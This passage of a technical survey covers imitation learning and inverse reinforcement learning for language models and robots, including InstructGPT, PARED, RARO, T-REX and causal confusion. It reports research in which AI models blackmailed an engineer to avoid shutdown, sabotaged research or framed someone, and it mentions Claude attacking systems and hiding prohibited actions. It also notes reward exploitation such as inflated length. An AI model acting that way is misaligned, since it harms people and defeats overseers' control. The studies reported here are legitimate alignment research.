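Demonstrations alone improved the model considerably. Contractors preferred the SFT model's responses to those of GPT-3, even when GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples. Training on the rankings then added a gain of similar importance, since contractors preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model to the SFT model of the same size 73.4 percent of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. Rankings include responses that no expert would write, so the model can learn from them how bad its own mistakes are.

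Ouyang and colleagues also found that loss on held-out demonstrations was a poor guide to quality. The loss began to rise after one pass through the data, which usually means that training should stop. But the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving, so they trained for 16 passes. In the robot-control experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, held-out error fell while performance got worse.

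In training, the contractors gave priority to helping the user, even when a request might be harmful. But in the final evaluation they gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues said was what they really cared about. So the reward and the standard of performance differed here too, although both came from people's judgements.

### Answers that no program can check

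For mathematics and programming, developers have since found a simpler source of reward. A program called a verifier checks whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and the result is used as the reward for reinforcement learning. No such program exists for an essay, an open-ended research question or a financial analysis. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, attribute this to criteria that are hard to specify and acceptable answers that vary widely. A program that compared an essay with a reference answer would reject most good essays.

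Human rankings can fill the gap, but collecting them takes time and money. Examples of good answers are often already available, such as highly rated replies on question-and-answer sites. Several research groups have therefore returned to the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and tried to infer a reward from demonstrations that developers would otherwise use only for SFT.

### PARED: a reward with eight features

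Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward to properties that a person can name. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes every response with eight numbers:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model assigns on a scale from 1 to 10
- the shares of the response that belong to each of five topics, which a statistical program finds from the words that tend to occur together
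- the length in tokens

A judge then uses these numbers to estimate whether a response came from the expert or from the model in training. The judge is a logistic model, one of the simplest classifiers. It computes a weighted sum of 44 terms, which are the features, their squares and the product of each pair, and converts the sum into a probability D that the response came from the expert. The reward for the response is log D.

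Training begins by fitting the judge to the demonstrations and to the model's own responses to the same prompts. Reinforcement learning then changes the model to raise its reward, again with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. As the model changes, the program refits the judge to recent responses, because they may no longer differ from the expert's in the ways the first ones did. This is the same adversarial training of policy and classifier as in GAIL, except that the classifier receives only the chosen features.

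PARED is also close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Wiliński and colleagues prove that the judge can do no better than chance if and only if the averages of all 44 terms are the same for the model as for the expert. If the judge used only the eight features, this would be Abbeel and Ng's condition. PARED has the same limitation, since the model doesn't have to reproduce anything in the demonstrations that the features don't measure.

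### Does the inferred reward improve on copying?

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, answering each prompt once for an adult and once for a child. A single 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to answer both audiences, with a separate judge for each. Another language model then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers left out pairs where its choice depended on the order. The table shows how often the trained model won.

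| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | not reported |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | not reported |

Direct preference optimisation trains the model to favour the expert's response over one of its own, without a separate reward. With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT followed by PARED did best for both adults and children, although its lead over direct preference optimisation is small and may be partly due to chance. PARED used the same 4,000 demonstrations as SFT, so a model already trained to copy them could still learn more from them.

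The last row shows what the judge contributed. Two of PARED's features are the judge's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which already reflect what the writer of the scoring instructions considered a good answer. Training directly on the average of the two scores made the SFT model worse, while PARED, which used the demonstrations to decide how to combine the features, made it better. When the experiment was repeated with Gemma 3-4B, however, the simple average did better, reaching 75.9 percent after SFT compared with 61.8 percent for PARED.

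Without SFT first, PARED did worse than SFT when there were 4,000 demonstrations and better when there were 500. Most of the disadvantage seems to have come from one badly chosen feature, length, rather than from a need to copy demonstrations before learning from an inferred reward. When the researchers removed length from the features, PARED reached 84.6 percent whether or not SFT came first. PARED without SFT also outperformed SFT, by 71.7 percent to 56.1 percent, in a test with different prompts and with demonstrations by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

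Length became a more serious problem when the researchers stopped refitting the judge. Its weights on length were positive, so it generally scored longer responses as more like the expert's. Starting from the SFT model, reinforcement learning raised the average response length from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the judge scored a random demonstration above a random model response only about 8 percent of the time. The win rate fell to 58.1 percent, well below that of SFT alone.

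With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8 percent, as shown in the table. Once the model began to write too much, length no longer distinguished the expert's responses, so the new weights stopped rewarding it. Because the features had names, the researchers could trace the fault to particular weights, which would be much harder in a judge with billions of parameters.

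It is less clear why PARED works. As the theory predicts, training from the original Qwen model moved the eight features closer to those of the demonstrations, cutting a measure of the distance by 69 percent. But the distance grew in the runs that started from SFT, so the gain after SFT can't simply come from a closer match on the features. The evaluation also relied on a single AI judge, which may favour certain styles or lengths. Despite the paper's title, no human wrote any of the demonstrations.

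### Learning to reason from finished answers

Expert answers often leave out the reasoning that produced them. A model that reasons before it answers could reach the same answer in countless ways, and computing SFT's loss exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all of them. Cai and colleagues avoid this calculation by judging only the answer. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it, and the critic then compares this answer with the expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie.

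The critic earns a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer by mistake. If the critic calls a tie, both get a partial reward. In the settings the researchers compared, the critic's reward for a tie was slightly more than a half, so a critic that can't tell the answers apart gains more by calling a tie than by guessing. This addresses a problem with GAIL, whose reward stops being informative as the learner approaches the expert's level.

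RARO was tested on three tasks. In Countdown, the model had to combine four whole numbers to make 24. In DeepMath, it had to solve general mathematics problems. In the third task, it wrote poems, and GPT-5 compared them with an expert's.

| Training | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
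| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | no verifier |

(The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the others 7 billion.)

On Countdown, RARO nearly matched training with a verifier, and the model learned to propose a combination, check it and go back if the total was too high. The demonstrations contained no such search, and the SFT model didn't learn it. In the psychologists' terms, the RARO model emulates the expert, meaning that it aims for the same result but finds its own way to reach it. Its score also rose with a higher token limit, up to 61.3 percent at 4,096 tokens, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7 percent whatever the limit.

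Countdown is the easiest case for a critic, because checking a sum takes much less skill than finding it. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem, training with a verifier clearly outperformed RARO. Poetry is the only one of the three tasks that lacks a verifier, and there RARO improved greatly on SFT, but GPT-5 still chose the expert's poem three times out of four.

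Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to train a critic that scores the steps of an argument. A critic trained only to separate the expert's reasoning from the model's might learn to recognise the expert's style. The researchers therefore label the model's reasoning as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert and bad if it reaches a different one. They also add copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted as bad examples, so that both styles appear among the good and the bad examples.

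This improves the critic but weakens the claim that R-AIRL needs no verifier. When a mathematics problem has one right answer, checking whether an answer agrees with a correct expert's is almost the same as verifying it. The method would be harder to apply to an essay, where two good writers may reach different conclusions.

In seven of nine combinations of model and test, at least one of R-AIRL's three versions beat SFT. The versions had the critic score the reasoning at every token, at every fifteenth token or only at the end. Scoring only at the end worked best of the three in seven of the nine combinations. With Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems, it reached 85.8 percent accuracy, compared with 70.1 percent for SFT and 38.4 percent for scoring every token. Detailed scores are still useful for finding errors in the reasoning, which the critic did with up to 86.1 percent accuracy.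 Fanconi and colleagues also used the learned reward to choose the best of 16 answers, which improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points.

### The reward inside a copy

These experiments treat copying and inferring a reward as alternatives. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that SFT already does both, in a precise but limited sense. Their proof uses the model of choice from maximum causal entropy IRL, in which an action's probability depends on its long-run value Q. A language model calculates its probabilities in the same form, by exponentiating a score for each token and dividing by the total. If these scores are the Q values and V(s) is the logarithm of that total, then

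log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Without discounting, the long-run value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the text that results, s′:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Together, the two equations give the reward for each token:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When these rewards are added up over a response, each V cancels against the next, and the value after the last token is zero. For a response y to a prompt x, that leaves

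total reward = log π(y | x) + V(x)

IQ-Learn, an IRL method, looks for the Q values that maximise the average total reward of the demonstrations minus V(x). This difference equals the average of log π(y | x), which is what SFT maximises. The two methods are therefore the same if there is no discounting, each token has a deterministic effect on the text, and IQ-Learn has no additional penalty that favours some rewards over others.

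The last condition explains why copying can still be less informative than IRL, despite this result. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the implied reward of a response is the logarithm of the probability that the copy writes it. Rawat and Rust used the same kind of reward as their example of one that records an expert's habits without explaining anything about the goal. IRL reduces to SFT when only the demonstrations constrain the reward. PARED gets something different from the same data because it adds the eight features as a constraint and then tests the reward on the model's own responses.

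Li and colleagues did manage to improve SFT models with a reward taken from SFT itself. For each token, they used

reward = log π(a | s) for the finished SFT model − log π(a | s) for the same model halfway through SFT

The subtraction is needed because log probabilities are never positive, so a model that maximised only the first term could score higher by writing less. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The researchers changed a correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and stayed about the same for most other tokens. The halfway model helped to locate the wrong token, which SFT's loss doesn't do.

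Reinforcement learning with this reward produced responses that GPT-4o preferred to the SFT model's in 55 to 67 percent of comparisons, across four models and three sets of prompts. Without the halfway model, the figure fell to between 40 and 51 percent. So the improvement depended on comparing two stages of training, not only on the reward in the finished model.

A formula that Zeng and colleagues give for choices under a reward suggests why this works. If training multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, then training the halfway model on this reward would produce the finished SFT model. Li and colleagues started from the finished model, so the same reward pushed it further in the direction SFT had already moved it. This helps if that direction is good, but it can't reveal an aim that the demonstrations left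 out.

### Examples of good conduct

How well a model generalizes beyond its training examples matters most when the examples teach it how to behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model, working as an office assistant, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In the other dilemmas, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

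The researchers first tried ordinary demonstrations. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong. Misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The model's actions in these responses were just as good as before, but it often explained its values instead of ignoring the chance to do wrong. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent.

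Training used SFT on both datasets, so the second was still imitation, but its demonstrations were different. A recording of a driver shows only what the driver did, but a written response can include the reasons for an action, and the model then learns to produce the reasons along with the action. This removes some of the ambiguity. Without the reasons, an example of an assistant answering its emails without blackmailing anyone doesn't show whether the assistant rejected blackmail or never thought of it.

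The most efficient demonstrations were less like the tests. They showed a user asking for advice about an ethical dilemma they faced, and the model giving a thoughtful answer that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit of its general behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour on the audit, so a developer who looked only at the original tests would have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

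The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each response using the relevant part of the constitution, and when the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from stating reasons and how much from better answers in general.

The researchers also trained a model on material that contained no demonstrations in the usual sense: documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. This cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Their explanation is that when a model's safety examples don't cover a situation, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One of the tests supports this explanation,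 because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in it when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports a related result, that teaching models the content of a document about how they should behave improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They ran most of the experiments on two older models. They also don't fully understand why the documents worked better than conversations with the same content.

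Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging account from the same company. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. His team now studies what models compute internally, partly to predict how training will affect their behaviour, because neither the training examples nor the model's answers to similar prompts show how broadly it will apply what it has learned.

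## What demonstrations leave unsettled about the objective

A learner that generalised perfectly from its examples could still get the objective wrong, because one set of demonstrations can fit several accounts of what the expert wanted. Even flawless demonstrations are consistent with a reward of zero everywhere, and they can't distinguish a reward function from the same function modified by potential-based shaping. Real experts also make mistakes, so an observer has to decide which parts of their behaviour were intended.

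### A player who loses at chess

Suppose someone leaves their queen undefended in a game of chess and loses. Most people would say that the player wanted to win but missed a threat. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could work this out from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the policy π that the two produce together:

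p(R) = π

If the observer already knows the expert's whole policy, meaning what the expert would do in every situation, watching for longer can't help. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the expert in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity about the reward, but only if the observer knows how the expert makes decisions.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
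| To win | Looks a move or two ahead and overlooks threats |
| To lose | Makes the moves that the first player would make if given the opposite aim |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the aim |
| To make exactly these moves | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |

All five predict the same moves in every game. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any reward, some planner turns it into the observed policy. An agent that acts on its best guess at the reward therefore has no protection against a very bad result. Whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence gives it at least half of the largest possible loss.

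Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument that this doesn't help has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, and this takes only a few extra lines of program. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
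2. A few extra lines are also enough to build the last three explanations in the table from the policy. For example, the fourth player's reward is 1 for the move that the policy makes and 0 for any other. These explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. The second explanation comes from the first by reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it. The two reversals cancel, so the moves stay the same and the program is hardly any longer.

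A preference for simplicity can't distinguish a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose. This result holds for any programming language that can express the few operations involved briefly, as ordinary languages can. It could fail in a language invented to express the sensible explanation in a single character.

One possible objection is that the sensible explanation may be just as short as the strange ones. If a person's behaviour really does come from a reward and a planner, the shortest description of it may well contain both. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that this is unlikely, because a sensible explanation also has to settle how much of each choice to attribute to bias. People from different cultures disagree about that, and the same person may change their mind when someone argues with them. Even if the objection is right, the first two explanations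 are about equally simple, so the learner still can't choose between a reward and its exact opposite.

People manage to judge what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, such as that chess players usually want to win. In their example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house against Bob, who is betting confidently. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her. She calls, either because she wants his money and has worked out the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has those cards. An observer who could see how she reached the decision could tell which, but only if they knew what each part of her thought process represented. Watching her play a hand when she already knew Bob's cards would also help, if the observer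 assumed that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### How wrong the assumptions can be

Most practical IRL methods assume that the expert either always takes the best action or takes better actions more often than worse ones. People systematically depart from both patterns, so it matters how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in these assumptions.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person on a grid who considers only the next four steps and walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person considered both rewards, and chose with a little random error, will infer that the distant one can't be much larger. In the study's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the robot's inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some kinds made the reward easier to infer, provided the robot knew which kind the person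 had.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. More accurate models of people would then lead steadily to more accurate rewards. Hong and Bhatia also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they had to design these on purpose.

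In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out exactly which mistakes the standard models of an expert tolerate. A learner that assumes a perfect expert tolerates none. Another model assumes a *Boltzmann-rational* expert, whose choices become exponentially more likely as their value rises. A learner using this model still finds the best policies if the real expert follows some other pattern, as long as the expert takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. But to rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about how noisy the expert is. The same limit applies to the maximum causal entropy model. None of the three models guarantees that the learner finds the best policies if it has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what the expert's actions lead to.

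These results required an exact match, so a learner that was nearly right counted as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between two rewards, from 0 if they rank all policies identically to 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It proves that a mistake about the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of 0.5 or more.

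Shaping explains how. Suppose a driver's discount factor is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. The learner considers it harmless to add a potential of 1,000 for the right lane, because the added terms cancel when γ is 0.99. With the driver's real discount factor, they leave behind

(0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10

for every step that ends in the right lane, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. Psychologists' estimates of how people discount the future vary by much more than 0.01.

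Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. A driver who picks the right-hand lane 50.1 percent of the time is almost indistinguishable from one who picks it 49.9 percent of the time, but they prefer opposite lanes. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts mistaking one driver's preference for the other's as the largest possible error. The drivers would hardly mind the mistake, but a program that optimised the wrong driver's reward, with nothing else at stake, would choose the wrong lane every time.

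Skalse and Abate also criticise the assumptions behind Hong and Bhatia's guarantee. One is that a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true. Another is a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold in ordinary tasks. But Skalse and Abate's own results are worst cases, and they say that restricting the set of rewards the learner can choose from might avoid some of them. For instance, a reward built from a few features may be unable to represent a potential of 1,000 in the right lane. The true reward then has to be in the restricted set, and the designer can't check whether it is.

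The experimental evidence favours improving the models of people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the reward and more accurate ones caused smaller errors. Other researchers have built models of people who avoid risk or who overvalue the immediate future. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of the person from data as well, but ran into serious practical difficulties. An accurate model matters most when the aim is to learn what a person really prefers. If the reward is only a means of producing good imitation, an inaccurate one may be good enough.

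### Waiting for the brake light

An agent can copy an expert without a theory of what the expert wants, but it can still mistake what the expert was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to treat the light as a reason to brake, although it is an effect of braking.

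Suppose a two-minute recording at ten steps per second contains ten periods of braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first step of each period, when the light is still off, and at the first step after it, when the light is still on. That makes 20 errors in 1,200 steps, so the rule is right more than 98 percent of the time. But a car that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A network without the dashboard in its input has to use the road ahead, so it drives better even though it has less information.

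Testing the network on held-out recordings doesn't expose the problem, because the light predicts braking there too. The light stops being useful only when the network takes control. Compounding error usually starts with a small mistake, but here the network has learned the wrong rule from the beginning.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs. In the three Atari games, the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Networks trained with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those trained without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, the network with the extra input was better at predicting held-out expert actions but played worse.

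They found the same pattern in driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path. In the table, a lower prediction error is better.

| Inputs | Prediction error on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
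| Without recent path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

More recordings of the same kind won't necessarily help, because the misleading pattern is in all of them. De Haan and colleagues proposed experimenting instead:

1. Train one network to copy the expert from any subset of the inputs, by hiding a different random selection each time.
2. Let the network control the agent using one subset, and record the total reward for the run.
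3. Estimate from the results how much each input helps, and try more of the promising subsets.
4. Keep the subset that does best.

With 30 inputs there are over a billion subsets, so step 3 estimates each input's contribution separately instead of testing every combination. The method identified the true causes after tens of runs in both MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, and Hopper, a one-legged robot. GAIL needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper to do as well. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number in the corner.

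This method requires a score for every run, which designers turn to demonstrations to avoid. It needs only one total per run, though, so a person might supply it by judging whether each trip went well. The alternative is to ask the expert what to do in the states where policies based on different subsets disagree most. That worked with far fewer questions than DAgger in MountainCar and Hopper, but failed on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the real score. They tested both versions only on tasks where they had planted the misleading input.

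Choosing among the inputs also can't help if the real cause isn't one of them. For example, if the driver braked because of a horn and the system recorded only pictures, no subset of the pictures includes the reason for braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treat the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

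The problem persists in larger models. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and lists recent cases, including general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's position and ignore the instruction. Researchers have mostly fixed each case separately, and no fix has been shown to work for another case. They also disagree about the diagnosis, since one work the paper cites attributes the problem to distribution shift rather than confusion about causes.

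### What the expert never does

A careful driver's recordings contain no collisions, so they can't show what is wrong with colliding. Inverse reinforcement learning can still learn from what an expert avoids if the expert gives up something to avoid it. Suppose a delivery driver always goes round a marsh, which takes three minutes longer. If the driver also cares about time, crossing the marsh must be at least as bad as losing three minutes. It could be slightly worse or a thousand times worse, and the recordings would look the same. If the detour had no drawback, the recordings would not even show that the driver dislikes the marsh.

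In maximum entropy IRL, the weight on marshes almost stops changing once the model's routes also avoid them, because the model's average amount of marsh driving then nearly equals the expert's. At that point the penalty is large enough to justify a three-minute detour. If a closed bridge turns the detour into an hour, the learner may drive through the marsh.

The recordings also don't show why the driver avoids marshes. The ground may be too soft, or the land may be protected. If every marsh in the data is both soft and protected, any division of the penalty between the two features fits equally well. The division matters once the ground freezes, because then only the legal reason still applies.

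An inferred reward can't give weight to a feature that the designer left out, and the learner may attribute that feature's effect to another one. The features in Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator record lanes and distances but not sirens. If a driver moved to the right whenever an ambulance came up behind, a learner with only those features would infer a stronger preference for the right lane. It would then keep right on an empty road and fail to make way for the next ambulance.

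The learner may also be wrong about what the expert could have done. When a driver passes a closed exit, a program without information about the closure will wrongly count the exit as an option the driver rejected. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that even a perfect demonstration may reveal little about the reward. In its example, a grid has two areas of high reward, one higher than the other. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is "but little else". A path that visits both areas collects less reward but lets the robot estimate the reward much more accurately.

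### Doing the task well and teaching it well

Ordinary IRL assumes that the person performs the task as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is an inefficient way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher would also explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and demonstrate what to do if someone has left the pot on the heat too long, and the learner would ask what the buttons do.

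"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot should maximise the person's reward without adopting the person's desires. For example, a robot that learns someone wants coffee shouldn't want to drink it. Maximising the person's reward gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach.

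In one worked example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. If they consider only their own turn, they make two staples. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, averages the possible values, and makes 90 staples. But with such a weak preference, the person would rather have 50 of each.

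| The person makes | Person's items are worth | The robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

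The robot here treats everything the person does as an expert demonstration, yet the person still does better by not acting like an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect experienced users to depart from the behaviour that IRL assumes. The robot's mistaken inference that θ is exactly 0.5 does no harm in this example, but such a mistake could do harm elsewhere. If a driving instructor brakes early and hard to make a point, a program that takes this for normal driving will learn to brake that way everywhere.

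In a larger test, a robot used maximum entropy IRL to learn rewards on a grid from paths chosen by a program playing the person. The program balanced collecting reward against matching the feature totals that the robot would expect from someone with that reward. Over 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, these instructive paths beat expert ones on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by acting on what it had learned. The robot did best when it expected a moderately noisy person. If it expected perfection, too many rewards predicted the same path, and if it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing.

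No people took part, and they may find it hard to teach this way. Osa and colleagues object that in complicated robot tasks, a nearly optimal demonstration may be easier to give than an optimal lesson, because a teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns. For example, an experienced cook can make an omelette without knowing which steps would confuse a robot.

### Learning from attempts that fall short

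Sometimes the best available demonstrator isn't good at the task. Copying reproduces the demonstrator's level of skill, and standard IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior is nearly optimal. Syed and Schapire's method can do better than the demonstrator, but only if someone knows whether each feature is good or bad.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asked for a ranking of the demonstrations instead. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), trains a network to give each state a reward so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If Jᵢ and Jⱼ are the totals for two demonstrations, the network predicts that j ranks above i with probability

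exp(Jⱼ) / (exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ))

Training makes the given rankings as probable as possible. OpenAI later used the same formula for InstructGPT's reward model. To get enough examples from a dozen demonstrations, Brown and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of short clips, assuming that the clip from the better demonstration was better. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames of the game.

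Ranked demonstrations provide information about the reward that unranked ones lack. If one demonstration is ranked above another, the reward can't be zero everywhere, because a zero reward would give both the same total. The ranking also shows the direction of improvement, so the learned reward can keep rising for behavior better than the best example. Poor demonstrations also reach bad states that an expert avoids, so they provide some of the evidence about those states that expert demonstrations leave out.

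The demonstrations for the main experiment came from partly trained game-playing programs. The table compares the best demonstration with T-REX, GAIL and a form of behavioural cloning that uses only states. The score for each learned method is the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
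| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, more than doubling its score in four, but scored nothing in the other game, Hero. Even where the score was higher, the learned reward didn't always match the aim of the game. In Pong, it favoured long games that ended without a big win or loss, probably because the better demonstrations had lasted longer. In Q*bert, it predicted the scores of good play poorly, and the policy got its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

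The rankings in this experiment also came from the games' real scores, which a designer without a reward would not have. Brown and colleagues therefore paid people online to read a short description of each game's goal, watch pairs of demonstrations and pick the better one. Depending on the game, these people's choices agreed with the real scores for 63 to 88 percent of pairs. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In another experiment, on simulated robots, the researchers assumed that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones, instead of having anyone rank them. On most tests this worked about as well as the true ranking.

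In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a ranking is one of the assumptions that behaviour alone can't provide. A chess player's lost games don't show whether the player wanted to lose. If someone ranks a win above those games, we learn that losing wasn't the goal, provided that the person ranks sincerely and can tell good play from bad.

The learner still has to infer what made one attempt better than another, and it can confuse causes as an imitator does in the brake-light example. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of rewards learned from people's preferences in three robot tasks. The learned rewards relied on misleading features even with large numbers of comparisons. Demonstrations intended to teach the learner reduced the data needed, but every method the study tried for collecting preferences was prone to the same confusion.

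## Whether imitation is safer than optimising an objective

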